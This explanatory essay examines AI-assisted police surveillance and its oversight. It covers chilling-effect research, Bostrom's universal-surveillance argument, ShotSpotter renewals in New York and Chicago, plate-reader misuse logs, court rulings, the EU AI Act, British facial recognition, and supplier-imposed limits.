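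Xinjiang is evidence that repression requires little technical sophistication. Many of the app's rules were simple, such as checking whether the person driving a car was its registered owner, and the government also sent more than a million officials to visit or stay with families. Modern AI could do some of the watching those officials did. But Xinjiang is a poor guide to how a democracy with independent courts would use AI.

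### Do people behave differently when watched?

A chilling effect occurs when people avoid lawful activity because they fear being watched. The best-known studies compare online behavior before and after June 2013, when Edward Snowden's revelations made US internet surveillance widely known. Jonathon Penney (2016) found that visits to Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related subjects fell by roughly a fifth. Alex Marthews and Catherine Tucker found that Google searches for sensitive terms also fell, but by much less.

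These studies measured what people did rather than what they said they would do. But news coverage changed at the same time, and people may have lost interest in some subjects for other reasons. Penney compared the articles with less sensitive ones, which helps, but no comparison can fully account for changes in the news.

Andreas Lichter, Max Löffler and Sebastian Siegloch (2021) studied a much more intensive system, the informer network of the Stasi, East Germany's secret police. Some of its district offices recruited more informers than others, so the researchers compared counties on either side of district borders. Years after reunification, people in the more heavily watched counties trusted others less, were less likely to vote and earned less. The border comparison makes this fairly strong evidence of lasting harm, but Stasi informers were often friends or colleagues, and a camera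 may damage trust between neighbours less.

Daragh Murray, Pete Fussey and colleagues interviewed activists, journalists and others in Uganda and Zimbabwe, who described avoiding meetings and censoring themselves because of surveillance. Interviews like these can't measure how common the effect is, but they suggest that it depends on what people think the government will do to them. Cameras that would deter a dissident in Kampala from going out may therefore have little effect on Londoners who trust the police.

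### Bostrom's case for watching everyone

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom argues that preventing a catastrophe might one day require universal surveillance. He imagines physicists discovering an easy way to make a nuclear bomb from household materials. Even if almost nobody wanted to destroy a city, a few people among billions would.

Bostrom describes a "high-tech panopticon" in which everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones. AI would analyse the recordings, and human officers would review anything suspicious and intervene. He calculates that at $140 a person each year, it would cost less than 1% of the world's economic output. He doesn't claim that such a dangerous invention will come, and he acknowledges that the system could entrench a tyranny. His argument can be set out in six premises:

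| Premise | Does the police evidence bear on it? |
|---|---|
| Research may produce a technology that lets a few people cause mass destruction | No |
| In a large population, somebody would use it | No |
| Governments couldn't reliably prevent its discovery or spread | No |
| Stopping nearly every attempt would then require watching everyone | A little |
| Universal surveillance would catch nearly every attempt in time | Yes |
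| The protection would be worth the risk of abuse | Yes, in part |

If there were one attempt a year, surveillance would have to catch about 99.9% of attempts to give a 90% chance of getting through a century without a disaster. The Essex cameras caught half of the actors who walked past them. However, someone building a weapon would spend weeks under observation, and ten independent opportunities to detect them, each succeeding half the time, would together catch 99.9% of attempts. The opportunities wouldn't be fully independent, since a person who knew how to hide from the system once could probably do it again.

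False alerts are a weaker objection here than in ordinary policing. If the system scanned eight billion people a day with a false positive rate of 0.001%, it would produce 80,000 false alerts. At ten minutes each, fewer than 2,000 reviewers a day could check them remotely, which is very little work if it prevents the destruction of a city. But reviewers who almost never see a real threat tend to miss one when it appears. And because real attempts would be so rare, evaluators could measure the system's sensitivity only by staging attempts, which might not resemble real plots.

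In Xinjiang, the state turned mass monitoring against a minority, while police in London have scanned millions of people and made few mistaken stops. Neither case shows how likely abuse would be if everyone had to wear a tag that nobody could switch off. The risk could also outlast the government that introduced the tags, because a later government would inherit them.

The low base rate is a reason to monitor a narrower group where possible. If a weapon required unusual materials or equipment, governments could watch the suppliers and buyers instead of everyone. With a false positive rate of 0.001%, screening 100,000 buyers a day would produce about one false alert a day, compared with 80,000 a day for the whole world. Bostrom's case for universal surveillance is strongest for a weapon that anyone could make from common household items.

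## Who oversees the monitors?

Auditors, journalists and researchers have exposed many problems with police surveillance, but they can't stop police from using the tools. Councils and courts sometimes can, but they rely on others for the facts and often act years late.

| Overseer | What it can see | What it can stop |
|---|---|---|
| Vendor | Its own data, but seldom what officers found | Its own service |
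| Police department | Alerts, searches and whatever officers record | Any use of the tool |
| Auditor or inspector general | Police records, usually after the fact | Usually nothing |
| City council | What police and vendors disclose | Purchases, if local law gives it a vote |
| Privacy commission | Proposed policies and purchases | Usually nothing, because it only advises |
| Court | Evidence in the case before it | Practices that break the law |
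| Data protection regulator | Records it demands from police | Unlawful use of personal data |
| Journalists and researchers | Records that officials release or insiders leak | Nothing directly |

### New York renews its contract

In June 2024, auditors for the New York City Comptroller, an elected financial officer, concluded that the police department's data did not support renewing ShotSpotter's contract, which was due to expire that December. The city had spent more than $45 million on the system.

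*NYPD's ShotSpotter Gunshot-Detection System* (2024), an audit by the New York City Comptroller, reports that police rejected three of its five recommendations. The rejected recommendations were to evaluate the system thoroughly before renewing it, to adopt a performance standard that takes unconfirmed alerts into account, and to publish figures on alerts, errors and response times. The auditors found that officers reached alerts 1 minute 38 seconds faster than 911 reports of outdoor gunfire, while the system's vendor advertised a five-minute difference.

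The department said an evaluation before the renewal wasn't feasible. That may have been true with six months left, but police had used the system since 2015. The department also said outsiders could misread the figures because later investigation changes them. Crime statistics have the same problem, and the department publishes those weekly with a note that they may change. Its best argument was that officers who respond to an alert may deter further crime even if they find nothing. It admitted that this effect is hard to measure, and studies in other cities have mostly found no fall in confirmed shootings.

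The Comptroller also registers city contracts. In February 2025 Brad Lander, then Comptroller, declined to register the renewal, though he could object only on procedural grounds. According to the New York City Comptroller's *Comptroller Lander Declines to Register ShotSpotter Contract Renewal* (2025), the deal added an optional fourth year, which city rules didn't allow, and lacked some legal approvals. He did not base the decision on the audit. SoundThinking replied that the police had asked for the extra year and that the problem was easy to fix. Less than two weeks later, SoundThinking (2025) announced a three-year renewal worth about $21.8 million.

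Lander also complained that the contract gave SoundThinking no incentive to reduce false alerts. The company replied that the contract contained strict standards with financial penalties. Both were right, because the penalties apply to missed gunfire and the formula doesn't count false alerts.

New York's police renewed the contract without doing the evaluation or publishing the figures others needed to judge whether it was worth the price. The renewal wasn't necessarily a bad decision. The Manhattan Institute's *New Report* (2025) quotes VerBruggen's view that the technology improves investigations "at the margins" but takes some money and officers' time, and a city could reasonably pay for that.

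### Chicago votes to bring the sensors back

Chicago's mayor cancelled the system, and it shut down on schedule despite the council's attempts to save it. In May 2024, aldermen voted 34 to 14 to require a council vote before the city removed sensors from any ward, as reported in WTTW News' *City Council Votes 34-14 to Endorse Effort*. They voted again in September, days before the shutdown, to let the police superintendent sign a new contract. WTTW News' *City Council Votes 33-14 to Again Rebuke Mayor Brandon Johnson’s Decision* reports that Johnson called that measure illegal and promised a veto.

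WBEZ's *New police stats give Chicago City Council ammo to support keeping ShotSpotter* (2024) reports that officers responded more than two minutes faster to an alert alone than to an alert that came with a 911 call. Both groups of responses involved an alert, so the difference doesn't measure how much time the alerts saved.

Chicago began looking for a replacement for ShotSpotter in February 2025, and nine firms bid, including SoundThinking. By June 2026 the city still hadn't chosen one. ABC7 Chicago's *Chicago's search for ShotSpotter replacement stalls amid delays from Procurement Department* (2026) reports that the mayor's allies on the council questioned whether the city needed the technology at all.

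In October, the city's chief procurement officer, Sharla Roberts, announced a pilot of gunshot detection in six police districts on the South and West Sides. WTTW News' *Chicago to Test New Gunshot Detection System* (2026) quotes her as saying the pilot would "independently evaluate vendors' claims" and check privacy safeguards before the city made a long-term investment. It was due to start by 3 November, the day almost 72% of voters asked for gunshot detection back. A week later, after angry objections from aldermen, Roberts said the city had halted the plan and would test products from several firms instead of one. WTTW News reported that she gave no firm start date.

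On 18 November, the council voted 43 to 7 to press for a contract. Lum's *Chicago City Council sets 30-day deadline for ShotSpotter replacement* (2026) reports that Roberts has 30 days to award one or explain the delay, so she could comply without awarding a contract. As of 3 December, the pilot hadn't begun and the city had released few details, according to The Chicago Focal's *Chicago City Council to Weigh Divvy Contract Extension and Gunshot Detection Pilot* (2026). More than half of the council wanted Johnson to consider switching the old ShotSpotter equipment back on in the meantime.

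A pilot with several vendors could measure something that a single system can't. Suppose two products cover the same streets. One detects 80 real gunshots, the other detects 60, and 48 of these are the same shots. The second product therefore caught 60% of the shots that the first one caught. If it catches the same share of all shots, the total is

$$N = \frac{80 \times 60}{48} = 100$$

and the two products have sensitivities of 80% and 60%. In practice, both would tend to catch loud shots and miss quiet ones, so this method would make them look better than they are. It also requires someone to establish which bangs were gunfire, and it doesn't work if each vendor gets a different district.

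### When voters overrule an evaluator

Critics of the technology often understate the case for letting voters decide. Researchers can estimate how many minutes an alert saves, but not how much a city should pay for a small chance of finding a wounded person whom nobody has reported. Existing studies also don't rule out modest benefits. Residents may reasonably want an officer to come when someone fires a gun on their street, even if the visit rarely leads to an arrest.

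Some of the people closest to the problem also supported the system. Fourteen of Chicago's 18 Black aldermen voted to keep ShotSpotter in September 2024, according to the Chicago Crusader's *Black Aldermen vote to help Chicago keep ShotSpotter*. If an evaluator told them that their constituents shouldn't want it, that would be a political judgment.

A vote can't settle whether the system works, and voters can't sensibly weigh false alerts without knowing how many there are. Police stop relatively few people after alerts, so a majority can approve a system while a small minority bears most of the harm. Voters may decide how much money and inconvenience the technology is worth, but they can't waive someone else's right not to be searched without good reason.

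Detroit's council faced a similar choice in June 2026 and voted five to four to renew its $2.1 million ShotSpotter contract, according to WRGA's *Detroit City Council narrowly votes to renew ShotSpotter gunshot detection contract* (2026).

### New York's disclosure law

New York City passed the Public Oversight of Surveillance Technology (POST) Act in 2020. It requires police to publish a policy for each surveillance technology, describing what the technology can do, who may use it, how long police keep the data and how they check for misuse. The act doesn't give the city council a vote on purchases, and Biometric Update's *Biometrics oversight or toothless red tape* points out that it sets no limits on facial recognition.

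The police complied poorly at first. They grouped different tools under one policy, and the department's inspector general found in 2024 that they were still doing so. City & State (2024) reported, for example, that a four-legged robot called Digidog had no policy of its own.

The council tightened the law in 2025. Under the New York City Council's *Local Law No. 56* (2025), police must:

- post a draft policy at least 90 days before using a new kind of technology, and give the public 45 days to comment
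- name the manufacturer and product, unless this would endanger people or an investigation (the inspector general sees the name either way)
- name every outside body that can get the data
- log when they give data to outside bodies. The log can leave out most other government agencies, but must include US immigration and border authorities, except for some criminal investigations by joint task forces

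A companion law requires the department to audit its own use of facial recognition every year, according to intro.nyc, a site that publishes the council's legislation.

In 2022, the inspector general made 15 recommendations about the POST Act, and the police rejected 11 of them. In February 2026, the police reissued all their policies to comply with the new law. They now reject only three of the recommendations, have fully carried out six, and have partly carried out or agreed to another five, according to the New York City Department of Investigation's *Twelfth Annual Report on 26 Publicly Issued Reports* (2026). The inspector general had asked for most of these changes for years without success, so the new legal duty most likely explains the turnaround.

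The police still refuse to give the inspector general the data access and retention terms in their contracts with surveillance vendors. They also rejected a recommendation to track whether officers use each technology as its policy describes. They turned down an appeal process for children in the department's gang database who have had no contact with police for a year.

The POST Act has a larger gap. It requires police to search for evidence that a device is physically dangerous, such as a robot that might run over someone's foot, but not to publish how often the device is wrong. Police therefore don't have to report how often a microphone mistakes fireworks for gunfire and sends armed officers to the scene.

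### Do surveillance ordinances change what police buy?

More than 20 US cities and counties have gone further than New York by requiring police to get the council's approval before they buy or use surveillance technology. Police usually have to submit a policy and an impact report first, then report each year on how they used the technology. Many of these ordinances are based on a model from the American Civil Liberties Union.

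There is little evidence that these laws stop many purchases. Councils seldom reject a proposal, but police may avoid proposing tools they expect the council to refuse. A high approval rate therefore doesn't prove that an ordinance has no effect. A better study would compare what similar cities bought before and after some of them passed ordinances.

Oakland, California, has one of the country's best-known privacy commissions, which reviews surveillance proposals before the city council votes. In 2025 the commission declined to support a new contract with Flock Safety, a company that makes license plate readers. It made the arguments public but could not stop the purchase, and the council approved the contract that December.

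Police can also break the rules. In 2022, New Orleans limited facial recognition to searches for specific suspects in violent crimes and required police to report their searches to the council. Officers still spent two years receiving live alerts from a private network of more than 200 face-scanning cameras. The police chief paused the alerts in April 2025, and the public learned of them the next month from The Washington Post rather than through the council's reporting system.

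Voters can also weaken an ordinance. In 2024, San Franciscans approved a measure that lets police use a new surveillance tool for up to a year before submitting a policy for it.

Even an honest department may overlook something it is supposed to report. Meg Young, Michael Katell and P. M. Krafft studied Seattle's ordinance in 2019 and found notable cases in which city employees didn't recognise that a surveillance tool relied on algorithms. Reviewers who aren't told that a tool uses a classifier can't ask about its error rate.

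### Who checks the plate searches?

Flock's system logs each search, including who made it, when, and the reason the officer typed in. These logs have become some of the best evidence of police misuse of surveillance, mostly because outsiders obtained and read them.

Prosecutors say that between March and May 2025, a Milwaukee officer searched 55 times for the plate of someone he was dating and 124 times for that person's former partner. He gave "investigation" as the reason. One of the two discovered the searches on a website that compiles logs released under public records laws, and prosecutors charged the officer in early 2026. In Georgia, state investigators arrested the police chief of Braselton in November 2025 on charges that included using plate readers to stalk and harass people.

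Random checks would rarely catch such cases. If one search in a thousand is improper, a supervisor who reviews 100 random searches has about a 10% chance of seeing one. Software could instead list any plate that an officer has searched more than 20 times in a month. That rule would have flagged the Milwaukee searches within weeks. It would also flag legitimate investigations, but a supervisor could check those by asking for a case number.

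Some searches are disputed even though the officer had a police reason. In May 2025, 404 Media, a US technology news site, reported that a sheriff's office in Johnson County, Texas, had searched more than 83,000 cameras across the country for a woman who had ended her own pregnancy. The recorded reason included the words "had an abortion". The sheriff said her family feared for her safety. EFF later obtained records showing that deputies had opened a death investigation and asked prosecutors whether they could charge her.

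The search included cameras in Illinois, where state law bars police from sharing plate data for abortion or immigration enforcement. The Illinois secretary of state ordered an audit, and Flock cut off dozens of out-of-state agencies. In August 2025 the secretary announced that US border authorities had also had access to Illinois data, and Flock paused its pilot programmes with federal agencies. Flock made these changes within a few months because there was a state law, the logs were readable, and an official was willing to enforce the law.

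EFF analysed more than 12 million searches by over 3,900 agencies and found that more than 50 agencies had run searches connected with protests. Some of these searches may have been about real crimes committed at a protest, but the log entries are often too brief to tell.

Supporters of plate readers can fairly reply that the logs made the misuse in these cases provable. An officer who follows a former partner in a patrol car may leave no record. But the reason field works only if officers fill it in honestly. Flock added filters that block searches for prohibited reasons in some states, but an officer can get around them by typing "investigation".

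A few cities have switched their cameras off. The police chief of Mountain View, California, did so in February 2026 after an audit found that outside agencies had searched the city's data without permission. Evanston, Illinois, ended its contract with Flock in 2025. When Flock reinstalled cameras it had taken down, the city ordered the company to remove them and covered them with bags.

### What judges can stop

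A court can order police to stop surveillance, but only after someone who knows about it sues. Baltimore's surveillance plane photographed most of the city during daylight until the flights ended in 2020. In 2021, a federal appeals court ruled that the program had violated the Constitution because it let police reconstruct people's movements.

Plate readers have fared better in court. Norfolk, Virginia, installed more than 170 Flock cameras, which recorded one resident's car 526 times in about four and a half months. He sued, and in January 2026 a federal judge ruled for the city, finding that the network didn't track enough of anyone's movements to require a warrant. Under that reasoning, a larger network could require one. But cities add cameras a few at a time, so it isn't obvious when a court should step in.

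### The European Union's bans and their exceptions

The EU's AI Act prohibits some uses of AI by police. Since February 2025, it has banned using AI to assess or predict a person's risk of committing a crime if the prediction relies solely on profiling or personality traits. The ban doesn't cover AI that supports a human assessment of someone's involvement in a crime, if that assessment already rests on objective, verifiable facts linked to the crime.

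The scope of the ban depends largely on the word "solely". A fully automatic score like those Chicago used could well be illegal. A department could argue that its list falls outside the ban because officers review each name, though a reviewer who approves every name shouldn't count. According to the European Commission's guidelines, place-based prediction is generally allowed because it assesses places rather than individuals.

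The Act also bans police from using live facial recognition and other real-time biometric identification in public places, with three exceptions:

1. A search for specific victims of abduction, human trafficking or sexual exploitation, or for missing people.
2. Preventing a specific, substantial and imminent threat to life or safety, or a genuine threat of a terrorist attack.
3. Finding a suspect in one of a listed set of serious crimes, such as murder, rape or armed robbery, that carries a maximum sentence of at least four years.

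Even then, the country must first pass a law allowing the practice. Police must assess the effect on people's rights and register the system in an EU database. A judge or an independent authority must approve each use. In an emergency, police can start without approval but must request it within 24 hours. If the request is refused, they must stop and delete the data.

These rules would prohibit much of what London's police do. Their watchlists include people officers want to check are complying with court orders, which isn't one of the exceptions. The rules' list of crimes also leaves out shoplifting and ordinary burglary.

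The AI Act's limits on live use are narrow. Looser rules apply to searches of recorded footage, and the Act doesn't cover national security. Countries must report each year on how often authorities approved live use, but the Act doesn't say they must count false alerts. Enforcement is also uncertain. In 2025, Hungary banned Pride marches and extended police facial recognition to minor offences, including attending a banned march. Digital rights groups argued that this broke the Act, but the Act's penalties didn't take effect until five weeks after that year's march in Budapest.

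### British oversight

Britain has no law specifically about police facial recognition. Forces rely on their general powers to prevent crime, within the limits of human rights, equality and data protection law. National police guidance adds more detailed rules about watchlists and locations.

Those general laws have some force. In 2020, the Court of Appeal ruled that South Wales Police had used live facial recognition unlawfully. Officers had too much freedom to decide whom to put on the watchlist and where to use the cameras, and the force hadn't done enough to find out whether the software was biased. Forces then wrote stricter policies and kept using the technology. In 2026, the director of Big Brother Watch and Shaun Thompson, the volunteer whom London police stopped after a false match, lost a challenge to the Metropolitan Police's policy. They had argued that it still left officers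 too much choice about where to put the cameras.

Several regulators share oversight. The Information Commissioner's Office can order police to stop using personal data unlawfully. A separate commissioner for biometrics and surveillance cameras oversees a code of practice but cannot enforce it.

Even a regulator with strong powers can't act on a problem it doesn't know about. In December 2025, the Home Office published National Physical Laboratory tests of the software that police use to search custody photographs. At one setting, the false positive rate was 0.04% for white people, 4.0% for Asian people and 5.5% for Black people. The Guardian reported that police leaders had learned of the bias more than a year earlier and raised the threshold for a match. The share of searches that produced a possible match then fell from 56% to 14%. Forces complained about losing leads, and the leaders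 reversed the change. The Information Commissioner's Office said nobody had told it about the bias, despite its regular contact with the Home Office and police.

In December 2025, the government began consulting on a specific law and a new oversight body. The next month, before the consultation closed, it announced that it would increase the number of facial recognition vans from 10 to 50.

### When a supplier sets the limits

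A company can refuse to supply a tool for uses it considers wrong, even legal ones. In early 2026, the US Defense Department demanded that Anthropic allow its models to be used for any lawful purpose. Anthropic insisted on exceptions for mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons.

The department said it did not intend to spy on Americans, that the law already prohibited doing so, and that a private company shouldn't decide how the military carries out lawful missions. Anthropic answered that the law hasn't kept up with AI. US agencies can buy location and browsing data from brokers without a warrant, and a capable model could combine scattered records into a detailed picture of almost anyone's life.

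In late February, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and the department moved to label the company a supply-chain risk. OpenAI quickly made its own deal with the department and, after criticism, added wording that prohibited intentional domestic surveillance of Americans. Anthropic sued, and in March a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the measures against it, finding that they were probably retaliation for the company's public stance. In April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a related designation while it considered the case.

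The dispute shows that a supplier can refuse and that refusing can be costly. A refusal also has less effect if a competitor is willing to sell. The government had a valid concern about democracy, because nobody elected Anthropic, and a company that can forbid surveillance could later permit it. But the department's position assumes that the law already protects people adequately, which is doubtful when agencies can buy data they would otherwise need a warrant to collect.

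Suppliers also may not know how customers use their products. In September 2025, Microsoft cut off some services to an Israeli military intelligence unit after The Guardian reported that the unit was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's servers. Microsoft said it didn't look at customers' content, and it relied on the newspaper's reporting to find the breach of its terms. A supplier's limits are a useful extra safeguard, but they work best when a law sets the same limits for every supplier.

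### What working oversight needs

Someone outside the police and the vendor has to find out what happened in a sample of cases. New York's auditors had full access to police records and still couldn't say whether most alerts were gunfire, because nobody knew. The city could spend about $145,000 a year, 2% of what it pays for ShotSpotter, on an independent team to investigate a random sample of alerts.

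Outsiders also need to see the logs. Police shouldn't publish the plates of people under investigation, but they can release the officer's agency, the time, the stated reason and a code that shows which searches were for the same plate. An inspector with access to the full records could then follow up anything suspicious. Anyone an officer improperly searched for should be told, since the Milwaukee case came to light only because one such person checked.

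Police should routinely publish their errors. London's police publish false alerts from live facial recognition, which let outsiders see that most of them involved Black people. New York's police refused to publish comparable figures for gunshot alerts. Published counts leave out mistakes that no one noticed, but they allow critics and supporters to argue about the same numbers.

Someone must have the authority to suspend a tool when the evidence against it is strong enough, and the standard is easier to agree on before anyone knows the results. Suppose a contract requires at least half of alerts to be correct, and the independent team finds that 80 of 200 sampled alerts were. The estimated accuracy is 40%, with a margin of error of about 7 percentage points, so the system has clearly failed. The inspector general could then suspend it for 90 days while the vendor fixes the problem. The council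 could restore the alerts, but only by a public vote after seeing the error rate.
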